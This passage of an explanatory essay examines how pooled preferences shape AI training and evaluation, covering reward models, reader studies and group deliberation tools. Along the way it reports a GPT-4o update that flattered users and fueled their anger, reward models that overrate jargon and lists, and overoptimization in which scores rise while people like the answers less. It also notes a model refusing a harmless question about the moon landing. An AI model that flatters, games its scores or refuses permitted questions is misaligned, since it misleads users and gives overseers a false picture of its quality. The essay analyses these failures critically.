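The format of a conversation may matter too. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the hidden markers that show whose turn it is make a chatbot's answers more alike, even when it picks words more randomly. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists technical causes within reinforcement learning, including limits on how much each update can change the model, and proposes another, the gradual build-up of random variation over long training runs.

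These explanations are compatible, and some probably reinforce each other. In the standard solution, the score multiplies the probabilities the model started with. If supervised fine-tuning makes Elias the most common name and raters slightly favor familiar names, optimization will make Elias even more common. To learn how much each stage of training contributes, researchers need to measure the variety of the same model's outputs after every stage.

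### When the score stops matching people

The problems so far arise even when the score reflects what raters chose, but optimization also magnifies errors in the score. Suppose a reward model scores answers with bullet points 0.3 too high. Between two equally good answers, it would predict that 57 percent of people prefer the one with bullets, an error that developers could easily miss. With β = 0.1, a chatbot that initially used bullets half the time would use them 95 percent of the time after optimization.

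Errors like this are common. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of chatbot writing: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (the flattering agreement that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025). For each feature, they made 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature and had three people judge each pair. They compared these judgments with those of four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges.

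The reward models scored the answer with more of the feature higher over 60 percent of the time, and their choices differed from those of the majority of people on 39.4 percent of pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable, because a different three people could easily have produced a different majority. But the models' errors tended to favor answers with more of the feature. On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. The reward models' choices differed from people's on more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15 percent for lists, because people liked lists too.

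The training data partly explains this. When only one of two answers used a list, raters chose it 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4 percent of the time. Answers with technical terms may often be better for other reasons, such as the writer's expertise, but a reward model can learn to give credit for the terms themselves. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models further on examples where the answer with more of the feature was worse, but this only reduced disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent.

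Very little data can create such a bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with a reward model that favored lists 51 percent of the time in pairs that differed only in whether they used a list. When they added examples favoring lists, equal to 0.7 percent of the data, the figure rose to 77.5 percent. They then trained chatbots on the scores, and the chatbots used more lists and bold text. The researchers note that it's easier for a chatbot to change its formatting than to improve its content.

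Researchers call it *overoptimization* when the score keeps rising but people like the answers less. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is meant to prevent this, so replacing it with a reward for variety risks losing that protection. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested this replacement on summary-writing models of three sizes, with another AI model as the judge. At a training speed where the usual penalty worked well, all three models overoptimized, however large the reward for variety was. Slower training helped the smallest and largest models, but the smallest did about as well without any reward for variety. The middle one never beat its starting point.

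The experiment had only one run per setting, so the odd result for the middle model may be due to chance. It also doesn't directly test Xiao and colleagues' final version, which keeps the usual penalty for unlikely answers. But variety alone doesn't seem to stop a chatbot from writing bad summaries that score well, since there are many ways to write one.

Overoptimization and faithful optimization of a pooled score need different remedies. If the reward model overrates jargon, better ratings and more careful training can correct it. If it correctly predicts that two-thirds of people prefer D to each other toast, more ratings will only confirm that. Jiang and colleagues found a problem between these two. They collected 25 ratings for each item, and reward models matched people's ratings less well for answers that were similar in overall quality but divided the raters. Scores are therefore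 least reliable where tastes differ most, though some of the mismatch is unavoidable because such answers have similar average ratings, which leaves little to predict.

A developer can check for overoptimization by showing raters answers from before and after training. If the later answers score higher but raters prefer the earlier ones, the developer has pushed the score too far. But this comparison won't reveal the problem with the toasts, because people would choose D over a random earlier toast more often than not, even in the case where their average liking fell from 2.9 to 1.0. To find the problem, the developer has to ask people how much they like the toast, or whether they would rather have none.

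## Checking whether anyone wants the result

A poll, an average or a reward model gives a maker only a prediction of what people will like. To check that prediction, the maker has to show people the finished thing and let them reject it. Nobody seems to have run this test properly on *America's Most Wanted*.

### How to run the test

Each person should see the whole artifact, because a clash between two popular features shows only when both are present. They should also judge it independently, since someone who has just heard four colleagues praise a toast may go along with them.

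The maker should test the artifact against the things people could have instead, including whatever they use now, the best rival, and nothing at all. The choice of alternatives can decide the outcome. The wanted painting would probably beat the unwanted one, but it would be less likely to beat a calendar picture of a lake.

Each person then picks a favorite, marks everything they would rather go without, and rates every option. It helps if the choice has consequences, such as having to take the chosen picture home, because people are often polite about things they won't have to keep.

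The maker should use the replies to report the share of people who chose the artifact first, the share who would rather have nothing, the mean rating, and the mean rating in the group that likes it least. The first figure shows how close the artifact is to being nobody's first choice, and the second shows how close it is to being unacceptable to everyone. The maker should also find the share of people who rated each rival above the artifact and report the largest, which shows how close the artifact is to being Pareto-dominated.

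It is best to choose the groups, such as new users and regular ones, before looking at the ratings, because someone who tries enough ways of dividing people up will find a group that, by chance, looks badly served.

A small test also can't prove that nobody wants the artifact. If 3 percent of people would choose it first, a random sample of 100 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). For a popular chatbot, 3 percent of users is millions of people.

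### Why the mean isn't enough

Suppose everyone rates artifact X at 6 out of 10. Half of them rate artifact Y at 10 and the other half rate it at 2. People can already get artifact Z, which everyone rates at 7.

| | First half | Second half | Mean | Chosen first, from all three | Lowest group rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (new) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0% | 6 |
| Y (new) | 10 | 2 | 6 | 50% | 2 |
| Z (existing) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 50% | 7 |

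X and Y have the same mean and tie in a direct vote. But when Z is also an option, nobody picks X and half the people pick Y. Everyone prefers Z to X, so X is Pareto-dominated, while Y is not.

X does better on acceptability. If people would rather have nothing than something they rate below 5, everyone would accept X, but half would refuse Y.

Whether X or Y is worth making depends on what happens to Z. If people can still choose Z, adding X changes nothing, while adding Y raises their average liking from 7 to 8.5 because half of them switch to it. If the new artifact replaces Z, either one lowers the average to 6, so the maker should keep Z. X makes sense only where Z isn't available and everyone has to share one thing.

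A test against a single weak alternative would not reveal any of this. If the maker compares X only with an old version that everyone rates at 5, X wins every vote.

### Music that listeners improved

Some products of pooled taste pass at least part of this test. *Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) describes DarwinTunes, a program that bred short loops of music according to listeners' ratings. According to Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012), the program kept 100 computer-generated loops, each eight seconds long. Listeners rated 20 at a time on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". The program then paired the ten best-rated loops to produce 20 new ones, which mixed their parents' musical elements and replaced the 20 that had been rated. Small random changes added new material.

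The first loops were little more than noise. Over 2,513 generations, ratings from 6,931 people shaped them into something that the biologist Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, compared to electronic dance music. New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct* reports 85,533 ratings and 50,480 loops, or fewer than two ratings per loop. One listener's odd taste could easily eliminate a good loop, but over hundreds of generations such accidents mostly canceled out.

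In a separate test, the researchers had people rate 2,000 loops drawn at random from the whole history, without knowing which generation each came from. Average liking rose quickly for the first 500 or 600 generations, then leveled off. By generation 100, loops in a comparison population that bred without ratings had much less clear chords and less complex rhythms, so the improvement came from the listeners' choices.

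MacCallum and colleagues attribute most of the plateau to loops passing on their qualities less faithfully, rather than to conflicts between listeners' tastes. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* adds that the loops stopped improving before they reached the combination of chords and rhythm that the researchers estimated to be most appealing. MacCallum told New Atlas that as the tunes became more complex, random mixing broke up combinations that worked, so that a new loop might get two basslines or two tunes. The result was again incoherent even though every part came from a loop that people liked, but here listeners heard each new combination and could reject it.

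Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, object that DarwinTunes is essentially a search for pleasing tunes, whereas real culture also changes because people reshape what they pass on. That is a fair criticism of DarwinTunes as a theory of how music develops, but someone trying to make pleasing tunes wants such a search.

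The retest shows that people liked later loops more than earlier ones, but not that anyone would choose them over other music, because the test included no other music. Leroi called the loops danceable but said you wouldn't want to listen to them all night, and he suspected that many of the raters were "little ravers" who got the music they already liked. The share of "I can't stand it" ratings would have roughly measured how many people found a loop unacceptable, and a maker who copies the method should report it next to the average.

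### Readers and AI writing

Readers often rate AI writing above human writing when nobody tells them which is which. An early example is *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, for which Porter and Machery (2024) used ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model. In the study, 696 people rated ten poems, five by well-known poets and five that ChatGPT wrote in the style of other poets. The AI poems scored about a point higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale, and each one scored higher than all five human poems. Porter and Machery suggest that people who seldom read poetry prefer simple poems and mistake the complexity of the human ones for incoherence.

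The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) titled his reply *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. But a banal poem can still be popular, and Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* that language models tend to produce work of this kind. One of their examples, an imitation of Byron from Porter and Machery's study, rhymes "pride" with "denied" and "above" with "love".

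One test of the idea compared ten winning entries from a very-short-story competition with new stories that GPT-4o wrote from the same premises. Readers generally enjoyed the AI stories more. When asked which story in each pair was kitschier, they chose the AI story 59.5 percent of the time, but their answers depended heavily on what they thought "kitsch" meant.

| What readers took "kitsch" to mean | Readers | AI story judged kitschier |
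|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to take in | 17 | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% |
| Niche taste | 27 | 42.2% |

In a pilot study with 60 readers, these differences almost exactly canceled out, leaving an overall figure of 50.7 percent. Anyone who looked only at that figure would have concluded that readers saw no difference. Readers who used "kitsch" to mean bad art mostly applied it to the prize-winning human stories, which fits with people enjoying the AI stories more.

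An overall figure can also hide a small group with a different opinion. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three chatbots and writers from leading graduate programs to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. The judges, who didn't know who had written what, were 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. The trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, but the general readers chose the chatbot's passage as better written 50 to 62 percent of the time, depending on the chatbot. Because general readers outnumbered trained readers by 18 to 1, a single average would have shown a mild preference for AI and almost no sign that the trained readers disagreed.

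The general readers also hardly agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their judgments of writing quality scored 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this to diverse tastes, though careless reading would produce much the same result.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar comparison, but scores each pair of passages by majority vote. Experts favored the human passage in 82.7 percent of pairs, and lay judges favored it in 44.0 percent. Majority voting makes judges seem to agree more than they do. If three judges each independently pick the human passage 73 percent of the time, their majority picks it 82 percent of the time.

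After Chakrabarty and colleagues trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of the author it was imitating, the trained readers switched to favoring the AI passage, choosing it for quality 58 percent of the time. The general readers, who had already leaned toward AI, chose it 70 percent of the time. This seems to be partly because the extra training removed quirks such as clichés. So the trained readers had probably objected to the usual chatbot style, which remained even when the chatbots were told to imitate a particular writer. The passages were short and came from chatbots that companies have since replaced, so the study is better evidence about how readers differ than about how well AI writes now.

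More recent studies mostly find that general readers like AI stories, but their designs limit what they can show. In research by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, AI stories scored 6 percent higher than human ones for quality and 8 percent higher for being engaging, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). But each of the 1,682 participants read only one of six stories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, so the study can't show which story any of them would have preferred.

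In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) avoided this problem by having 20 people each read two ChatGPT stories and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia. The AI stories got slightly higher ratings, and more people preferred them. However, the sample was tiny, and because two of the three stories were AI-generated, readers choosing at random would pick an AI story two-thirds of the time.

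Literary translation is a clear case of something acceptable that few people choose first. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026), most participants were pleasantly surprised by the AI versions, and one said they would have had "no inkling" that AI was involved if the book had been on their shelf at home. Participants still generally preferred the human translations. The consensus was that the AI versions could serve as first drafts for expert translators but shouldn't be published on their own. A publisher who asked readers only whether the AI translation was good enough to read might have got a yes without learning that they preferred the human one.

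All these results also depend on what readers know about how the text was written. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes experiments in which people enjoyed the same text less when they believed AI had helped to write it, and nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the effect. A blind test is the right way to find out whether people like the words, but if the finished book will carry an AI label, the maker should also test it with the label.

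Reporting results reader by reader can help explain why readers disagree. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) did this for seven readers who compared 60 pairs of stories. Two relied mostly on whether a story was engaging and authentic, and another two gave some weight to every quality they rated. Seven people are too few to establish types of reader, but a maker who sees such a pattern knows what to ask a larger group.

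### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update on users before releasing it, and that those users liked it.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The developers, like voters who choose pizza toppings one at a time, had approved the changes separately and got a combination they didn't want.

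But OpenAI also tested the combination. Its automated evaluations generally looked good. It then ran A/B tests, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the old one. The results suggested that people liked the update. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none specifically flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked it. The company chose to rely on the user results and finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025.

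OpenAI began to withdraw the GPT-4o update three days after releasing it. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The A/B tests are decent evidence that many people preferred the new version, at least at first, so it was some people's first choice and the old version did not Pareto-dominate it. It would therefore be wrong to call it a product that nobody wanted. The tests missed harm to some users. Separating the results by group might have helped, but someone whose anger the chatbot had just endorsed may well have clicked thumbs-up. To catch that harm, OpenAI would have had to ask people again days or weeks later, or look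 for the behavior directly, as it has since said it will.

OpenAI concluded that it should have paid closer attention to its expert testers, and it now says it will block a launch based on their warnings even when A/B tests look good. That seems sensible, although a single case isn't enough to judge how reliable the testers are. The company doesn't say how often the testers have felt a model was slightly off and been wrong.

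Tastes also differed more than the withdrawal suggests. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users campaigned to keep the older model, and the company brought it back for paying subscribers. These users clearly preferred GPT-4o to the newer model, though they weren't asking for the April update, which had been gone for months. In its first statement on that update, OpenAI had acknowledged that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

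### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

A test can also mislead because people judged a different artifact from the one they will get. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. A 100-point lead there means winning about 64 percent of votes against the lower-ranked model.

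This score came from a different model than the one people could download. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that the leaderboard version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had labeled the entry "experimental", and that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized models. But there was no warning that the results didn't apply to the public version.

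LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could see what voters had chosen. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Reward models also tend to overvalue surface features like these. LMArena then added the public version, which ranked around 32nd, according to a user's post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

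The votes were real, so people did want the experimental model's answers, at least when they saw one pair at a time. The leaderboard didn't test whether they would have wanted the emoticons every day.

Some users could still have wanted the public version even though it ranked 32nd. The ranking averages over all voters and all kinds of requests, and it doesn't account for differences in which models people can use. Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, advertised that Maverick could run on a single host machine. A company that needs to run a model on its own hardware couldn't have used many of the higher-ranked models.

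## Choosing among whole artifacts, or making more than one

Makers who suspect that one averaged product would please nobody can still use people's preferences. They can let people choose among complete versions, make different versions for different people, or deliberately follow one taste. Each option requires more resources than a poll or involves a tradeoff.

### Drafting, predicting and voting

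A group that wants to act together often needs a text that all its members can accept, but a text that averages their views may contain nothing that any of them believes. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google DeepMind built to write better texts. The system is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people debating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

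About five people consider a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each privately writes a short paragraph. One language model drafts a batch of group statements from these paragraphs. A second model, the *personalized reward model*, uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The Schulze method, a voting rule, then picks a winner from the predicted rankings. A draft that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote wins, and if there is a cycle, the rule settles it by the sizes of the majorities.

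The members rank several of these winning drafts themselves, and the same rule picks one. They write critiques of it, the machine produces revised statements, and they vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question. Unlike an ordinary reward model, the machine keeps each person's preferences separate until the vote.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, most of them from a crowdsourcing website. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a randomly chosen participant who got some training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. People preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Its statements were longer (126 words to 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and it doesn't show that people would prefer the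 machine's statements to a professional mediator's.

The surveys after each round are better evidence that people wanted the statements. In 67 percent of cases, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had originally written. The group statement had an advantage because it was more polished and had been through a round of criticism, but the preference still suggests that people wanted it.

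Critiques helped too. People preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. They also preferred it to statements the machine had revised without the critiques, so they weren't just favoring the later version. The researchers estimate that minority opinions made up 29 percent of the weight in the first statements, matching the minority's average share of the group, and 36 percent after the critiques.

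The simulated election's contribution is less clear. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a follow-up by the machine's developers, reports that the election did more than any other part to win people's endorsement. But *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tried the procedure with a small general-purpose model and found no clear benefit from more drafts. On a measure where lower is better, the statements scored 15.54 with one draft, and so no election, and 15.55 with fifty. Tessler and colleagues had trained their model on people's actual preferences, so the election probably helps only when the model predicts preferences well.

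### Did the groups really agree?

After using the machine, groups were less divided. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, while it didn't change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. A demographically representative sample of 200 people showed a similar increase.

Several critics object to treating this as success. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* points out that the designers built the machine to produce agreement and then used agreement to measure how well deliberation had worked. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine reduces people to writing and rating opinions, in private and alone. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, calls the result "underdetermined", because the members may have reasoned their way to common ground or the machine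 may simply have found wording they could all accept.

These are good objections to replacing democratic debate with the machine. They matter less to someone who only wants to know whether people like a text, because wording that everyone can accept is then the goal.

Trust in the algorithm could also distort the results. Participants knew that it had written the group statements, and MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarizes Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg's concern that people may have trusted it because they misunderstood the choices behind its design. Other people may trust AI too little. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped run it.

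Nobody has shown that the method works for large groups. In a follow-up, the developers warn that with large groups it might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance", which is the original problem again. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the results in stages. That would be easier to check, but a view held by one person at each table, or 100 people in all, could disappear in the first stage.

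### Giving minorities a veto

Like other majority rules, the Schulze method can override a large minority. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example with 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, it wins.

One proposal is to let any group block a statement if its members agree on enough better ones. With 100 statements, a group containing 30 percent of the voters can block a statement if all of them prefer the same 71 or more others. A group of 49 percent needs 52 others. The statements that no group can block form the *proportional veto core*. In the example, almost any minority could block the insult, because its members all prefer the 99 neutral statements.

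Such a statement always exists. To find one, voters take turns crossing out the statements they like least, each removing an equal share, until only a small share is left.

To test this, Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 voters with different backgrounds and write 100 statements on each of six political topics. They scored each method by how far the strongest objection to its chosen statement exceeded what a group needs to block it, so a score of 0 means no group can block it. On abortion, a veto rule given only 20 voters and 20 statements averaged 0.0008, the Borda count 0.0075, and the Schulze method 0.0108. Picking the statement with the most first-choice votes averaged 0.0865, worse than picking at random.

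They also asked a chatbot to write a common-ground statement itself, first for a mixed group of voters and then for conservatives only. These are the scores for abortion:

| | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Chatbot, told only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Chatbot, shown 20 statements and 20 voters' rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| Chatbot, shown descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
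| A random statement | 0.0700 | 0.1360 |

The chatbot did well with mixed voters, but its statement for the conservatives was often worse than a random one, even after it was given their rankings. It seems to default to a version of common ground that suits a broad population better than a particular group.

These voters were simulated, which matters because Flechtner found that groups of AI agents had only about a third as much diversity of opinion as human citizens' assemblies. However, the standard voting rules came out in the same order on datasets of real people's rankings. The guarantee is a theorem, so it doesn't depend on the simulation, but it does depend on which statements are in the pool. If someone fills the pool with statements that a minority dislikes, that minority will rarely find enough better ones to block anything.

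### A constitution written by the public

AI developers can replace some of their raters' choices with a *constitution*, a list of principles that a model uses to choose between answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project let the public write one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 US adults proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but it excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

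The researchers used the voting patterns to sort people into two opinion groups. For each rule, they multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, and kept rules that scored above about 0.72. A rule that 86 percent of each group supports scores 0.74 and is kept. A rule that 95 percent of the larger group and 70 percent of the smaller one support also has about 86 percent support overall, but it scores 0.67 and is left out.

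*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this "a kind of rule by the majority". That description is only partly fair, because the smaller group can block a rule that the larger one loves. But the method doesn't protect a minority spread across both groups.

The method also has the main weakness of a feature poll. The researchers chose each rule separately and left the model to deal with any conflicts, which they acknowledge will need "much more human input and care". Unlike the makers of the polled paintings and songs, they ran a controlled test of the finished product. They compared a model trained on the public constitution with one trained the same way on Anthropic's own.

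The two models did about equally well at mathematics and general knowledge, and raters found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. Raters' harmlessness scores for the two models differed by 22 points, which corresponds to one model winning about 53 percent of comparisons, but the paper labels the scores inconsistently, so it's unclear which model did better.

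So assembling popular rules didn't produce a bad chatbot. It's unclear whether it produced one that the public wanted, because the raters were hired separately. The most direct test would have been to ask the 1,002 participants which model they preferred, but the researchers didn't report doing this.

### Why the second-favorite product can sell better

A company can also stop looking for one product that suits everyone. In a 1962 Harvard Business Review article, the marketing researchers Alfred Kuehn and Ralph Day described the *majority fallacy*, the mistake of assuming that a company should make whatever most people prefer.

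Suppose 70 of 100 buyers want mild salsa and 30 want hot. Mild wins every taste test, so six companies already make it. A seventh company can expect about 10 buyers if it also makes mild salsa, and 30 if it makes hot. A taste test measures how many people prefer a product to one rival, but sales depend on what else is in the shop.

The best-known example is the work of Howard Moskowitz, a psychologist who tests foods for manufacturers. Malcolm Gladwell described it in The New Yorker in 2004. In the 1980s, Campbell's asked Moskowitz to improve its Prego spaghetti sauce. He had the company's kitchens make 45 versions that differed in sweetness, thickness, spiciness and so on. People in four cities each ate eight to ten of them and rated them from 1 to 100.

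Moskowitz looked for groups of people with similar ratings instead of the sauce with the highest average rating. He found three groups. One liked plain sauce, one liked spicy, and one liked extra-chunky, which no supermarket sold at the time. Over the next decade, extra-chunky sauces earned Prego hundreds of millions of dollars.

In a similar example from a talk the same year, Gladwell said that one coffee designed for everyone might score 60 out of 100, while separate coffees for three or four groups might score 75 to 78. These are round figures. Moskowitz's method has an advantage over the polls behind the paintings and novels, because tasters didn't need to be able to say what they wanted and could discover that they liked chunky sauce by eating some.

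Each extra version needs its own recipe, packaging and shelf space, so making one is worthwhile only for a group large enough to cover those costs. The maker should also check that the groups are real by testing whether new tasters fall into the same ones.

### A fair set of statements

If a maker can offer only a few versions, some groups may be left out. Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues address this in *Generative Social Choice*, first released in 2023. They use a language model to write a small set of statements that fairly represents everyone's opinions.

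Suppose 100 people share five statements. The method assigns each person to one statement, with 20 people per statement. It guarantees that no group of 20 or more people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating their assigned statements below that level. In general, with *n* people and *k* statements, the guarantee covers every group of at least *n*/*k* people.

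The procedure finds the statement that 20 people can like most, judged by the least satisfied of the 20. It assigns those people to the statement, sets them aside and repeats the search with everyone else. As a result, no group of 20 would all rate another statement at 8 or more while all rating their own below 8. If 20 people would all rate some statement at 8 or more, then all 20 were still available when the first of them was assigned, so the procedure could have chosen that statement. Everyone assigned to the statement it did choose, including that first person, must therefore have rated it at least 8.

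The guarantee weakens as the number of versions falls. If people split evenly between iced and hot tea, a set of two must include both. With only one tea, the guarantee covers only the whole group, and since no temperature suits everybody, it would allow lukewarm tea. Chooi and colleagues make the same point when they distinguish their own approach, noting that a set of statements can protect minorities even if no single statement is common ground.

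The proof assumes that the language model can find the best statement and predict what people will think of it. Flechtner doubts that models can do this well on contested topics. But in a trial on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants said that the five statements represented them mostly or perfectly. That topic is less divisive than abortion, so Flechtner could still be right about contested topics.

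### Reward models that keep people apart

AI developers can make versions much more cheaply than a sauce company can, but they need to know which version each person wants. The simplest change is to record disagreement. The scorer that Siththaranjan and colleagues built gives each answer a range of scores, so developers can choose answers by the low end of the range instead of the middle. This favors answers that everyone finds decent over answers that divide people, though everyone still gets the same answer. On data that mixed judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, using the low end rated the harmful answer to a trick prompt higher about half as often as an ordinary scorer did.

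*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, identifies groups of raters with similar choices and trains a scorer for each group. It then trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. If the scorers captured how strongly people feel, this would handle the retirement toasts correctly. The chatbot would give the bit-of-everything toast when everyone likes it nearly as much as their favorite, and otherwise pick one of the other three at random. The researchers report that their method raised win rates over ordinary RLHF by more than 16 percent on average, and by more than 33 percent for minority groups, without making the majority worse off.

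Choices reveal only the differences between scores, so one group's scores could all be too high, and the method would then never treat that group as worst off. Developers therefore have to decide how to compare groups. They also have to decide how small a group can be. Suppose 99 people rate one answer 9 and another 4, while one person rates them 3 and 4. If that person counts as a group, the method picks the second answer because its lowest rating is higher, and 99 people each lose five points so that one person can gain one point.

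### Learning one person's taste

A developer could learn each user's taste separately instead of defining groups, but most people won't rate hundreds of answers first. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained a model to infer a new person's preferences from a few choices without further training.

They also gave it how long each choice took, because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the standard model of such decisions, doubling the strength of an already strong preference hardly changes what someone picks, but roughly halves their average response time. So response times can show how strong a preference is even when someone picks the same option almost every time.

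They tested the idea on 42 people who had repeatedly chosen between two pairs of foods, knowing that they would get one food at random from the pair they picked. These are the shares of choices that the model predicted correctly for people unlike those it had trained on, where guessing would give 50 percent:

| Choices seen from the new person | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 58.1% | 62.5% | 63.1% |
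| Choices and response times | 60.5% | 66.7% | 70.5% |

This is useful but not impressive, especially because the model also had each person's ratings of the foods and only had to infer how they weighed two foods against each other. With a chatbot, it would first have to infer what each person likes, and a slow choice might just mean that the answers were long.

Sun and colleagues say that adapting to new people from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible", but their proof covers a simplified model that can use the choices only in a fixed, linear way. Under their assumptions, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to one person's choices would eventually recover that person's preferences, though it would need many more choices than most users will make.

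### Following one taste on purpose

A maker can also give up on representing everyone. The image-generation company Krea did this with FLUX.1 Krea, a model it released in July 2025. Krea wanted to avoid the "AI look" of waxy skin, blurred backgrounds and dull composition, which it blames partly on training with many people's pooled preferences. A minimalist and a maximalist can both have good taste, but a model that averages their preferences may satisfy neither. Krea therefore trained the model on a smaller set of judgments that reflected its own taste.

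It made an exception for qualities that have a right answer, such as legible text and hands with five fingers, saying that large amounts of varied data do help with these. This seems sensible, since people who disagree about the number of fingers are mostly making mistakes, whereas their disagreements about style mostly reflect different tastes.

Krea is describing its own product, not reporting a controlled test. But as in Benoît and Kornhauser's dictatorship, at least one person should love the result. Everyone else might hate it, so this approach works best for things people can easily ignore, such as a novel or one image model among dozens.

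### When personal taste is the wrong target

Personalization can encourage flattery. Some people like a chatbot to agree with them, and a scorer trained on one such person's choices will learn to reward agreement faster than a pooled scorer, because no one else's ratings dilute that preference. Personal scorers could therefore reproduce the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o update for individual users. Developers can reduce the risk by personalizing only matters of taste, such as length and tone, and holding accuracy to the same standard for everyone.

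People also lose something when they no longer share the same songs and books. Part of the pleasure of a hit song is that everyone at the party knows it, and the reader of a novel written only for them has nobody to discuss it with. But training on pooled preferences can make culture poorer by giving millions of people the same metaphor about time. Several good versions, each with a large audience, may be a better compromise than one version for everyone or a different one for each person.

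A town can't paint a different mural for each resident, but it can show people complete sketches, ask which ones they couldn't stand to walk past, and choose among the rest. If two groups want very different murals and neither would accept a mixture, the town could toss a coin, or paint one now and the other in ten years. Similarly, even a chatbot that adapts to its users needs a single default for new ones. Developers should test that default on people who are unlikely to change it, since they will be the ones using it.

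### Which method to use

The right method depends mainly on whether people have to share the result and how much their tastes differ.

| Situation | Method | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| People want nearly the same thing, or will tolerate a near miss | One averaged version | It may be dull |
| A group needs one text that its members can all accept | Several complete drafts, critiques and a vote with minority vetoes | Members' time |
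| Everyone has to live with one object, and tastes clash | Complete sketches, a check for what people find unacceptable, then a vote or a coin toss | Some people still lose |
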